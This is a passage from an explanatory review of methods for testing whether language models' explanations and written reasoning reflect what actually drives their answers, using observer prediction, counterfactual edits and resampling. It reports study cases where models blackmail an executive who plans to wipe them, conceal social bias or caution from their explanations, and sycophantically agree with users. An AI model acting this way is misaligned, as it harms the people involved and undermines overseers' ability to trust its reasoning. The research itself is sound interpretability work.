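| Precision | 0.81–0.89 | 0.51–0.59 |
| Generality | 0.49–0.52 | 0.20–0.26 |
| New cases to which the whole explanation applied | 74 of 76 | 52 of 90 |
| Explanations split correctly | 96% | 57% |

The researchers suggest that models explain skills better than they explain how they use knowledge, since a small detail can change medical advice completely. For example, someone with chest pain during exercise may get different advice after mentioning a caffeine supplement. But the news summaries were also easier to predict, because most summaries mention the key event and an observer could have predicted this without reading the explanation.

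### What an observer could have guessed anyway

To find out what an explanation adds, a tester can compare observers who have read it with observers who haven't. If A₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* defines the gain as

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% has a gain of 30%, because it removes 30% of the errors.

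The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, with five other models as observers. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% depending on the model, and from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for predicting diabetes. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

The cases came from real records and differed in up to two features. The researchers argue that changing one feature at a time misses reasons that work together. But when two features change, a new answer doesn't show which of them mattered.

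Observers also gained nearly as much from another model's explanation of the same answer. A model's own explanation helped by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more, so about nine-tenths of the gain didn't depend on which model wrote the explanation. The researchers take the remaining advantage as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders don't.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern with three small models that answered questions about short passages. They asked a second question about each passage instead of editing it, and an observer predicted the model's answer. Explanations written after the first answer raised the observer's accuracy by only 3 to 4 points, while step-by-step reasoning written before the first answer raised it by 18 to 24. But the reasoning that added 24 points for predicting the model that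 wrote it still added 18 on average for predicting the other models. Much of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentioned an Office of Eastern Medicine, which helped the observer predict that the model would give no founding date for it.

Observers can also ignore an explanation and solve the problem themselves. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models as observers and had them predict the output of programs that sort texts into classes, such as biographies by occupation. Observers who saw only the task and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets. The program had misclassified half of the test items, so an observer who always gave the right answer would have scored 50%. To score higher, the observers must have made many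 of the same mistakes as the program.

Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_1" creates a different shortcut. Poché and colleagues wrote an "explanation" that only revealed which label meant "surgeon", and it beat every real explanation of the same kind. They recommend including such an explanation for comparison, using several observers, and testing more of the items that the program gets wrong. In the Mill Street case, the most informative edits would likewise be those whose effect an observer can't guess without the model's explanation.

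### Comparing stated causes with measured ones

A tester can also check an explanation without an observer, by measuring which parts of a case affect the answer and comparing them with the parts the explanation mentions. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. GPT-3.5 preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials, and its explanations mentioned skills and age but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time.

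Their method has six steps:

1. A second model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the applicants' ages, genders and traits.
2. It writes versions of the question in which one concept is changed or missing.
3. The model under test answers the original and each edited version 50 times, with an explanation each time.
4. The researchers estimate how much each edit changes the distribution of answers.
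5. GPT-4o counts how often the explanations name each concept as an influence.
6. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the effects from step 4 and the frequencies from step 5.

Step 4 uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If p(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and p′(y) its probability after the edit, the effect is

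Σ p′(y) × ln[p′(y) / p(y)]

summed over the possible answers. In the Mill Street example, changing "rose" to "fell" lowered the share of yes answers from 80% to 30%, an effect of about 0.58. The neutral edit lowered it to 73%, an effect of about 0.01. The measure ignores direction, so an explanation would get full credit for naming takings even if it had their influence backwards.

Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. They pooled information across questions to make the estimates less noisy.

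| Model | Social bias (90% interval) | Medicine (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42–1.00) | 0.50 (0.18–0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24–0.86) | 0.34 (0.05–0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28–0.91) | 0.30 (0.01–0.59) |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain, and newer models have replaced all three. The individual cases are more informative. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale, and the low-income man asks for help with measurements. When asked who is generally incompetent, GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined, and explained that the situation was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the references to the men's wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help, although the situation was no less ambiguous. They suspect that safety training makes the model cautious about social groups,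 but the model never mentioned this caution in its explanations.

The scores can mislead when nothing in a case affects the answer much. All three concepts in the bake-sale question had the same tiny effect on Claude, 0.03, so there was almost no variation for its explanations to match. Its explanations still scored 0.45, with an interval from −0.18 to 1.00. A single score also doesn't show what an explanation leaves out. GPT-3.5 had the highest score on the bias questions, but its explanations concealed social bias more often than GPT-4o's did.

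### Starting from a surprising answer

The tests so far start with an explanation and look for edits that could contradict it. CHIVE, the system that Karvonen and colleagues introduced in August 2026, starts with a surprising answer and uses edits to find its cause. The name stands for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It works in four stages:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
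2. **Screen.** Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers. It writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour.
3. **Investigate.** An agent makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and collects 30 new answers after each. A separate model applies the yes-or-no question to every answer.
4. **Verify.** A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

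A full investigation costs about $1 to $2. One investigation found that the parameter names "max" and "min" misled Gemma about a function's range. Gemma described the range correctly in about 13% of answers with both names, 83% after the agent replaced only "max", and 93% after it replaced only "min". The errors depended mostly on both names being present, much as a conclusion drawn from joint premises depends on all of them. Adding a comment that explained what the parameters did barely helped.

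Some findings contradict a model's written reasoning. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb* and explained the choice in its reasoning by the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 answers.

Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. They labelled a claim true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and false if it had changed it by 15 or less, and left out the results in between. The false claims are plausible, because the agent had thought each one worth testing. The researchers also removed confounded edits, effects that did not recur, and behaviours without a concrete cause.

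A "false" label doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant, since another feature may be enough to produce the behaviour. The 50-point threshold also excludes some real causes, because a behaviour's rate can't fall by 50 points if it occurs in only 40% of answers.

The researchers used the claims to evaluate three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labelled features. A predictor model read a conversation with Gemma-3-27B and estimated the probability that each claim was true, with or without one of the tools. The table shows how often the predictor would rank a random true claim above a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

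| Predictor | No tool | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two made Gemini considerably worse. Their output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely a causal link between them. For the natural-language autoencoder, a judge found an explicit link in only 0.6% of the true claims.

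In an earlier run, the same tool misled the predictor about a task involving the streaming site Twitch. Gemma had chosen the channel "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated function. Changing that default stopped Gemma from choosing the channel, but the predictor had thought the change would probably make no difference, because the tool's descriptions mentioned famous streamers.

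This result covers only tools that read activations. The researchers excluded tools that change them, because changing activations would come close to running the experiment. The activations may still contain the causal information in a form these tools don't extract.

### Training models to predict the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, on tens of thousands of claims about their own behaviour. For each claim, the model was given one of its own conversations and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change its behaviour. On new claims, both models improved greatly and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversations.

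The training also partly carried over to planted hints, such as a user's opinion added to a Reddit dilemma. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing the opinion would change its answer. Afterwards, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the answer did change and 9% of those where it didn't. The larger model never predicted a change before training, and afterwards it predicted one in only 11% of the cases where the answer did change.

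The improvement probably comes from learning how such models tend to behave, rather than from self-knowledge. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about each other, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

Training the models to write full explanations was less successful. The untrained models' explanations did not help observers with CHIVE's claims. The trained models' explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* got better results because its models explained decisions about tidy lists of features, while their own models explained odd behaviour in long conversations. Advice about Mill Street falls between these two cases, so neither result applies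 directly to it.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models during training when the reasoning they wrote before answering let an observer predict their answer to an edited question. In one setting, the edit removed a hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. In the other, a language model wrote a closely related question. The researchers kept only questions that the observer and the model being trained answered differently, so that the observer couldn't succeed just by giving its own answer.

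One of their questions is about someone who ate a husband's last donut after he had said he wanted it. The user adds that they don't think it was a big deal. Before training, gpt-oss-120b called the act minor and agreed with the user. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, but that it would adjust its response to match the user's view. It still gave in, but now said so in its reasoning. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that training can make a model's behaviour and its self-description match by changing either one. Here it changed the description, but developers could instead train the model to stop giving in.

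Training raised the observers' score by about 35 points with planted hints, but by only 2 with the related questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite this as evidence that good results with hints may overstate how well a method works in general. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because Hase and Potts used accuracy for the related questions, but for hints they combined the share of influential hints that the observer detected with the share of harmless ones it correctly did not flag.

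Broken down by type, the results on the related questions still support the warning. On questions about justice, reading the model's reasoning improved the observer's accuracy by 1.5 points before training and by 3 points afterwards. On everyday moral questions and legal questions, the model's answers became easier to predict after training, but its reasoning was no more useful to the observer than before.

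The researchers trained separate models for the two settings and found no transfer between them. The benefit also varied between types of hint. In one experiment, the observers' score rose from 34 to 72 for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53 to 57 for hints against one. A model that has learned to report when a professor's opinion influenced its answer may therefore still fail to mention that a fall in takings led it to decide against closing a street.

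## Editing a model's own written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an editor can change that text directly. Suppose a model reads the original Mill Street briefing and writes:

> (a) Takings rose by about 8% in two nearby cities after similar closures.
>
> (b) Shops on Mill Street would probably gain too.
>
> (c) The detours are short.
>
> (d) The city should close the street.

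To test whether the answer depends on (b), the editor does four things:

1. Let the model finish, and record its answer.
2. Cut the reasoning off just before (b).
3. Insert a replacement, such as "Shops on Mill Street would probably not gain".
4. Let the model continue from there, and compare its new answer with the first one.

An inference like (b) is a better choice than a fact like (a), which the model could correct from the briefing.

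The editor also has to decide what to do with the sentences after the edit. In the procedure above, the model writes them again. *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) instead uses a second model to rewrite one step at a time and keeps the other steps fixed. This isolates the edited step, but the later steps may still rest on the old version of it. In the Mill Street example, keeping (d) fixed would give the model its answer.

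### How far the answer's probability falls

Checking only whether the answer changed misses small effects, so some researchers measure how much less probable the original answer becomes. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, define the score of a step as

s = ln p(a | q, r) − ln p(a | q, r′)

where q is the question, a the original answer, r the original reasoning, and r′ the reasoning with the step replaced and everything after it rewritten by the model. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 80% to 40%, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means that the edit made no difference.

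Swaroop and colleagues replaced each step with an irrelevant fact from a similar subject area, reworded to match the model's style. For one small model, Mistral-7B, the average score on school arithmetic was 1.16, meaning the answer became about a third as probable. On yes-or-no questions that require several pieces of general knowledge, the average was 0.07, meaning the answer became only about 7% less probable.

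An irrelevant fact implies no particular answer, so a fall in probability may mean that the model's reasoning became incoherent, not that its answer depended on the missing step. Swaroop and colleagues found that scores above 8 typically came from incoherent text, while scores below 0.5 typically came from models that ignored the inserted fact or corrected themselves.

An unchanged answer is ambiguous too. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the first step in a GPT-4o-based agent's reasoning and used another model to compare the agent's answers before and after. The answer stayed essentially the same in 96% of cases on science questions, 92% on general knowledge and 20% on mathematics. These percentages are rough, since the paper mentions 500 questions in one place and an audit of 30 reasoning traces in another.

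In one case, the inserted step denied that humans cause global warming, and the agent's answer barely changed. Khanzadeh concludes that such reasoning is "theater", but also reports that the agents often spotted the contradiction in the next steps and went back to what they had learned in training. A well-informed person who found a false sentence in their notes would do the same. The result shows that the agent could reach its answer without that step, which is less surprising for a well-known fact than for advice about a street.

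### Replacements that imply a specific answer

A changed answer is easier to interpret when the new step implies exactly one answer. In their September 2026 study, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane built puzzles with this property. A puzzle might include these invented facts:

> The bron of Tavi is Grunkum. The pell of Grunkum is Sorv. The pell of Mebbo is Dask.

If the question asks for the pell of the bron of Tavi, the model should first write "Grunkum" and then answer "Sorv". The editor replaces "Grunkum" with "Mebbo". If the model uses the edited step, it should now answer "Dask". Any other new answer counts as disruption and gets no credit.

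Editing the text produced the predicted answer more often than changing the model's internal activity. The gap was 20.2 percentage points on puzzles with two lookups and 6.6 points on puzzles with six. Text edits therefore seem to overstate a model's reliance on its reasoning most on easy questions, perhaps because the model doesn't need the written step until the edit forces it to reread the text.

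Part of the gap may come from the technique, however. Even altering the internal activity for the underlying fact in the question changed the answer as predicted in only 83% of cases, compared with 88.2% for text edits. For the smaller of the two models, changing the internal activity worked in 68.4% of cases with two lookups but only 29.7% with six, so its written steps mattered less as the puzzles got harder.

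Ethical and policy questions rarely have such targets. After "Shops on Mill Street would probably not gain", a model could reasonably oppose the closure, or support it for cleaner air, so without an explicit rule the editor can predict only the direction in which the answer will shift. The editor could instead offer two options and insert reasoning that openly favours the one the model rejected, but the model can then take its new answer from the inserted text without reasoning.

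### Sentences the model would not have written

An editor may insert a sentence that the model would never have produced at that point. The model may ignore the sentence or treat it as a mistake, and the editor would then underestimate how much the model relies on sentences it generated itself.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with decisions instead of puzzles. In one scenario, the model is a company's email assistant. It reads that an executive will wipe it at 5pm and that the same executive is having an affair. Models sometimes respond with blackmail. The researchers edited the reasoning by inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as doubts, ethical concerns or suggestions to try something else. A second scenario involved whistleblowing.

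They wrote some of the sentences themselves, took some from other models, and took some from the same model's reasoning in other runs. They got the rest by a method they call resampling. They stopped the model at the chosen point, let it write many possible next sentences, and picked those with the intended meaning.

The first three kinds of sentence had small and inconsistent effects on how often the model resorted to blackmail or whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had larger effects and, for some targets, eliminated the behaviour.

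The immediate effects differed less. In the blackmail scenario, the model continued as before after 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of the resampled ones. But it changed its immediate plan about equally often, after 64.7% and 67.4% respectively. Many of the handwritten sentences therefore influenced the model at first, though it may have returned to its original plan later.

The model also sometimes changed its plan in a way the researchers did not want. In one run, they inserted "But wait, is this really the right approach?" while the model was considering the executive's passcode. The model then turned to reporting the executive's behaviour to others.

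A language model continues from the text in front of it, so the same sentence in the same place has the same effect whether the model or a person wrote it. The resampled sentences must therefore have differed from the handwritten ones in content or wording. Macar and colleagues matched meanings by comparing embeddings, which is imprecise, so some resampled sentences may have expressed a stronger or more specific doubt. To separate the effect of meaning from the effect of fit, a tester would need people to confirm that both kinds of sentence make the same point.

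For Mill Street, the editor could stop the model after (a), collect a hundred possible next sentences, and choose one that expresses doubt that local shops would gain. If none of them does, that suggests the model rarely considers the possibility. The main drawback is the amount of sampling required. Macar and colleagues generated 100 continuations for each sentence they studied in the blackmail scenario.

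### When the model restates a deleted point

Deleting a sentence may have little effect if the model makes the same point two sentences later. For example, if the editor removes (b) and the model then writes "local traders should benefit", the answer will probably stay the same even if it depends on that idea.

Macar and colleagues deal with this by resampling repeatedly. They remove the sentence, let the model continue, and search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the one they removed. If it is close enough, they cut the text there and resample again. They call the number of rounds before the idea stops reappearing its resilience.

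They then measure the idea's effect using only continuations in which it never returns. Let A be the model's final decision when the original sentence S is present, and A′ its decision in continuations that contain nothing similar to S. The effect is

D[ p(A′ | nothing similar to S appears) ‖ p(A) ]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that Matton and colleagues used to compare answers before and after edits to a case.

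In all four models tested, sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove. They disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed the decision (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Removing sentences that set out a plan had larger effects. When the researchers removed each sentence only once, without checking whether its content returned, all types of sentence seemed about equally important.

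Macar and colleagues found no evidence that a wish to survive led the model to blackmail, though anyone reading its reasoning would probably have concluded that it did. They don't rule the motive out, since it could influence the model without depending on the sentences that suggest it.

The larger effect of plans needs some caution, because a model that never mentions a threatening email in a continuation has probably already decided against blackmail. Keeping only such continuations therefore selects for a different decision as well as removing an idea. The same would happen on Mill Street if the editor kept only continuations that never recommend closing the street. The problem is smaller for (b), because a model can support or oppose the closure without mentioning local shops.

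### Influences that no single sentence carries

Some influences on a model's answer never appear in its reasoning, so there is no sentence to delete. Macar and colleagues studied 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, such as a professor's opinion, made a model more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they chose reasoning that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They moved its opening sentences to a copy of the question without the hint and had the model continue from there 100 times.

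The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual. The hint seems to have slightly biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. An editor who replaced one sentence at a time could find that no single sentence mattered much, even though together they made the hinted answer more likely.

Resampling can also measure a sentence's effect without any edit, by comparing how often the model answers yes when it continues from just before the sentence and from just after it. The researchers did this with Qwen3-8B as it decided whether to interview candidates for a computing job. Sentences that described a candidate as overqualified made a "no" more likely. A "no" followed the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" 99% of the time, but that sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already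 determined the answer. Likewise, replacing (d) would show little about why a model argues for closing Mill Street.

### Inserting an argument for the other side

*RFEval*, by Han and colleagues, comes closer to open-ended argument. It puts a whole passage of opposing reasoning at the start of the model's own, and the model continues from there. OpenAI's o3 wrote the passages, each with a subtle flaw that leads to a particular wrong answer. GPT-5 then screened the 8,499 items and kept 7,186, which cover seven kinds of task.

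The researchers define faithfulness through stance, meaning the answer that a piece of text supports. A model is faithful on an item if it meets three conditions:

- Without the insertion, its reasoning and answer take the same stance, or the text explains why the stance changed.
- With the insertion, the same is true of the whole text, including the inserted passage.
- The insertion changes the stance of the model's own reasoning or of its answer.

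The analysis includes only items where the inserted passage opposes the model's original stance, because an unchanged answer would otherwise be uninformative. The table shows the averages for twelve open models.

| Task | Faithful (%) | Items where the passage opposed the model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal decisions | 70 | 75 |
| Logic | 58 | 74 |
| Reviewing papers | 58 | 47 |
| Reading tables | 58 | 75 |
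| Understanding a text | 52 | 91 |
| Mathematics | 28 | 87 |
| Writing code | 24 | 63 |

Overall, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. The most common failure was inconsistency after the insertion. For example, the passage argues for answer B, and the model then gives answer A with no explanation of what was wrong with the passage. The answer may well be correct, but a reader can't tell from the text how the model reached it.

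Han and colleagues suggest that models do worse on mathematics and code because an error there must be fixed for the solution to work, so models correct it silently. Legal questions and paper reviews allow several defensible lines of argument, so a model can follow the inserted one without contradicting itself. This is encouraging for tests of informal arguments, but even these tasks have answer keys. The legal questions are multiple choice, and the reviews end in accepting or rejecting a paper.

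Larger models weren't always more faithful. Qwen3-32B scored 73.3%, while the much larger gpt-oss-120b scored 27.5%. Training mattered more than size. In two model families, reinforcement learning after training on worked examples lowered the score, from 60.1% to 46.3% in one and from 61.4% to 50.9% in the other. The researchers think this is because the rewards depend mainly on the format and the final answer, so explaining corrections doesn't increase a model's reward.

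A model's choice can also fail to match its reasoning when nothing has been inserted into that reasoning. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models six classic moral dilemmas and found that some appealed to universal principles while choosing actions that fitted more conventional reasoning. They didn't edit the reasoning, so their study can't show whether those principles influenced the choices.

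The most direct test on moral questions comes from *MOREBENCH* (2025), the benchmark that supplied Tennant and colleagues' dilemmas. For 30 dilemmas with two possible actions, experts wrote arguments of about 500 words for each action. The researchers recorded which action a model chose after its own reasoning, then replaced that reasoning with an expert's argument for either the chosen action or the other one. They repeated this five times.

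| Model, as the results name it | Choice changed after an opposing argument (%) | Choice changed after an agreeing argument (%) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.3 | 9.6 |

The identity of the second model is uncertain, because the method description lists a Qwen model instead of GPT-5-mini. The agreeing argument serves as a neutral edit, since it replaces the same text with similar human writing but supports the same action. Subtracting its effect leaves an effect of 79 to 83 percentage points from the change of side, so the foreign style can't explain much of the result. The paper concludes that written reasoning is "likely faithful" in this setting.

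### Faithfulness or compliance

That conclusion depends on whether replacing the reasoning shows how models ordinarily use it. The models clearly can base a choice on the text in their reasoning. But a model might normally decide from the dilemma itself, write a justification to match, and follow the text only when somebody has replaced it. Such a model would still change its choice when its reasoning was replaced with an opposing argument.

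*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the two possibilities as routes. Information can pass from the question through the reasoning to the answer, or take a shortcut from the question to the answer. Reasoning can contain everything needed for the answer even if the model used the shortcut. When a model writes its own reasoning, both routes usually lead to the same answer. An opposing argument makes them lead to different answers, so it can show which route determines the answer when they conflict, but not which one the model uses when they agree.

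If a model always acts on its written reasoning, whatever the source, an official who reads that reasoning will know what the model is going to do, so compliance isn't necessarily a fault. But a test of compliance rewards gullibility. *RFEval* counts a model as faithful only if its reasoning or answer first moves away from its original stance, so a model that immediately identifies the flaw in the inserted passage and keeps to that stance is scored as consistent but not faithful. Most failures came from inconsistency, so this rule probably isn't the main reason for the low scores, but it means that some of the "unfaithful" results may be sensible corrections.

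Training can make the distinction even less clear. Swaroop and colleagues trained models on continuations that an irrelevant inserted fact had diverted. On the general-knowledge questions, Mistral-7B's average score rose to 0.72, compared with 0.07 for a version trained only to give correct answers. The higher score may mean that the model relies more on its reasoning, or that it has learned to go along with whatever the text contains.

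For a second measure, which inserts nothing, the researchers cut off the reasoning at each step and measured how far the answer's probability fell. That score was also higher after the new training (0.64 compared with 0.21), so greater compliance with inserted facts doesn't explain the whole improvement. However, the training may have reduced accuracy. The paper reports no significant change, but Mistral-7B solved 41% of the arithmetic problems after the new training, compared with 50% for the other version.

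A high score today also doesn't guarantee that written reasoning will remain informative, because recent models increasingly solve hard problems without it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute described tests in which GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models could do this only for six-minute problems.

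A better test of whether a model responds to reasons would vary the quality of the inserted argument. *MOREBENCH*'s experts had already written weak, middling and strong arguments for one side of each of the 30 dilemmas to check the benchmark's scoring. Inserting the weak ones as well would show whether the models change their choice because of the reasons or just because the text favours an action.

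In the Mill Street example, the editor could write two passages of equal length against the closure. One would point out that most of the shops sell furniture, and the other that the street's name has ten letters. Neither should end with a recommendation, because the model could copy it. If the model opposes the closure equally often after both, it is probably not responding to the quality of the reasons. If only the first passage changes its advice, the editor can resample the model's own reasoning to see how often it raises the point about furniture without the passage.
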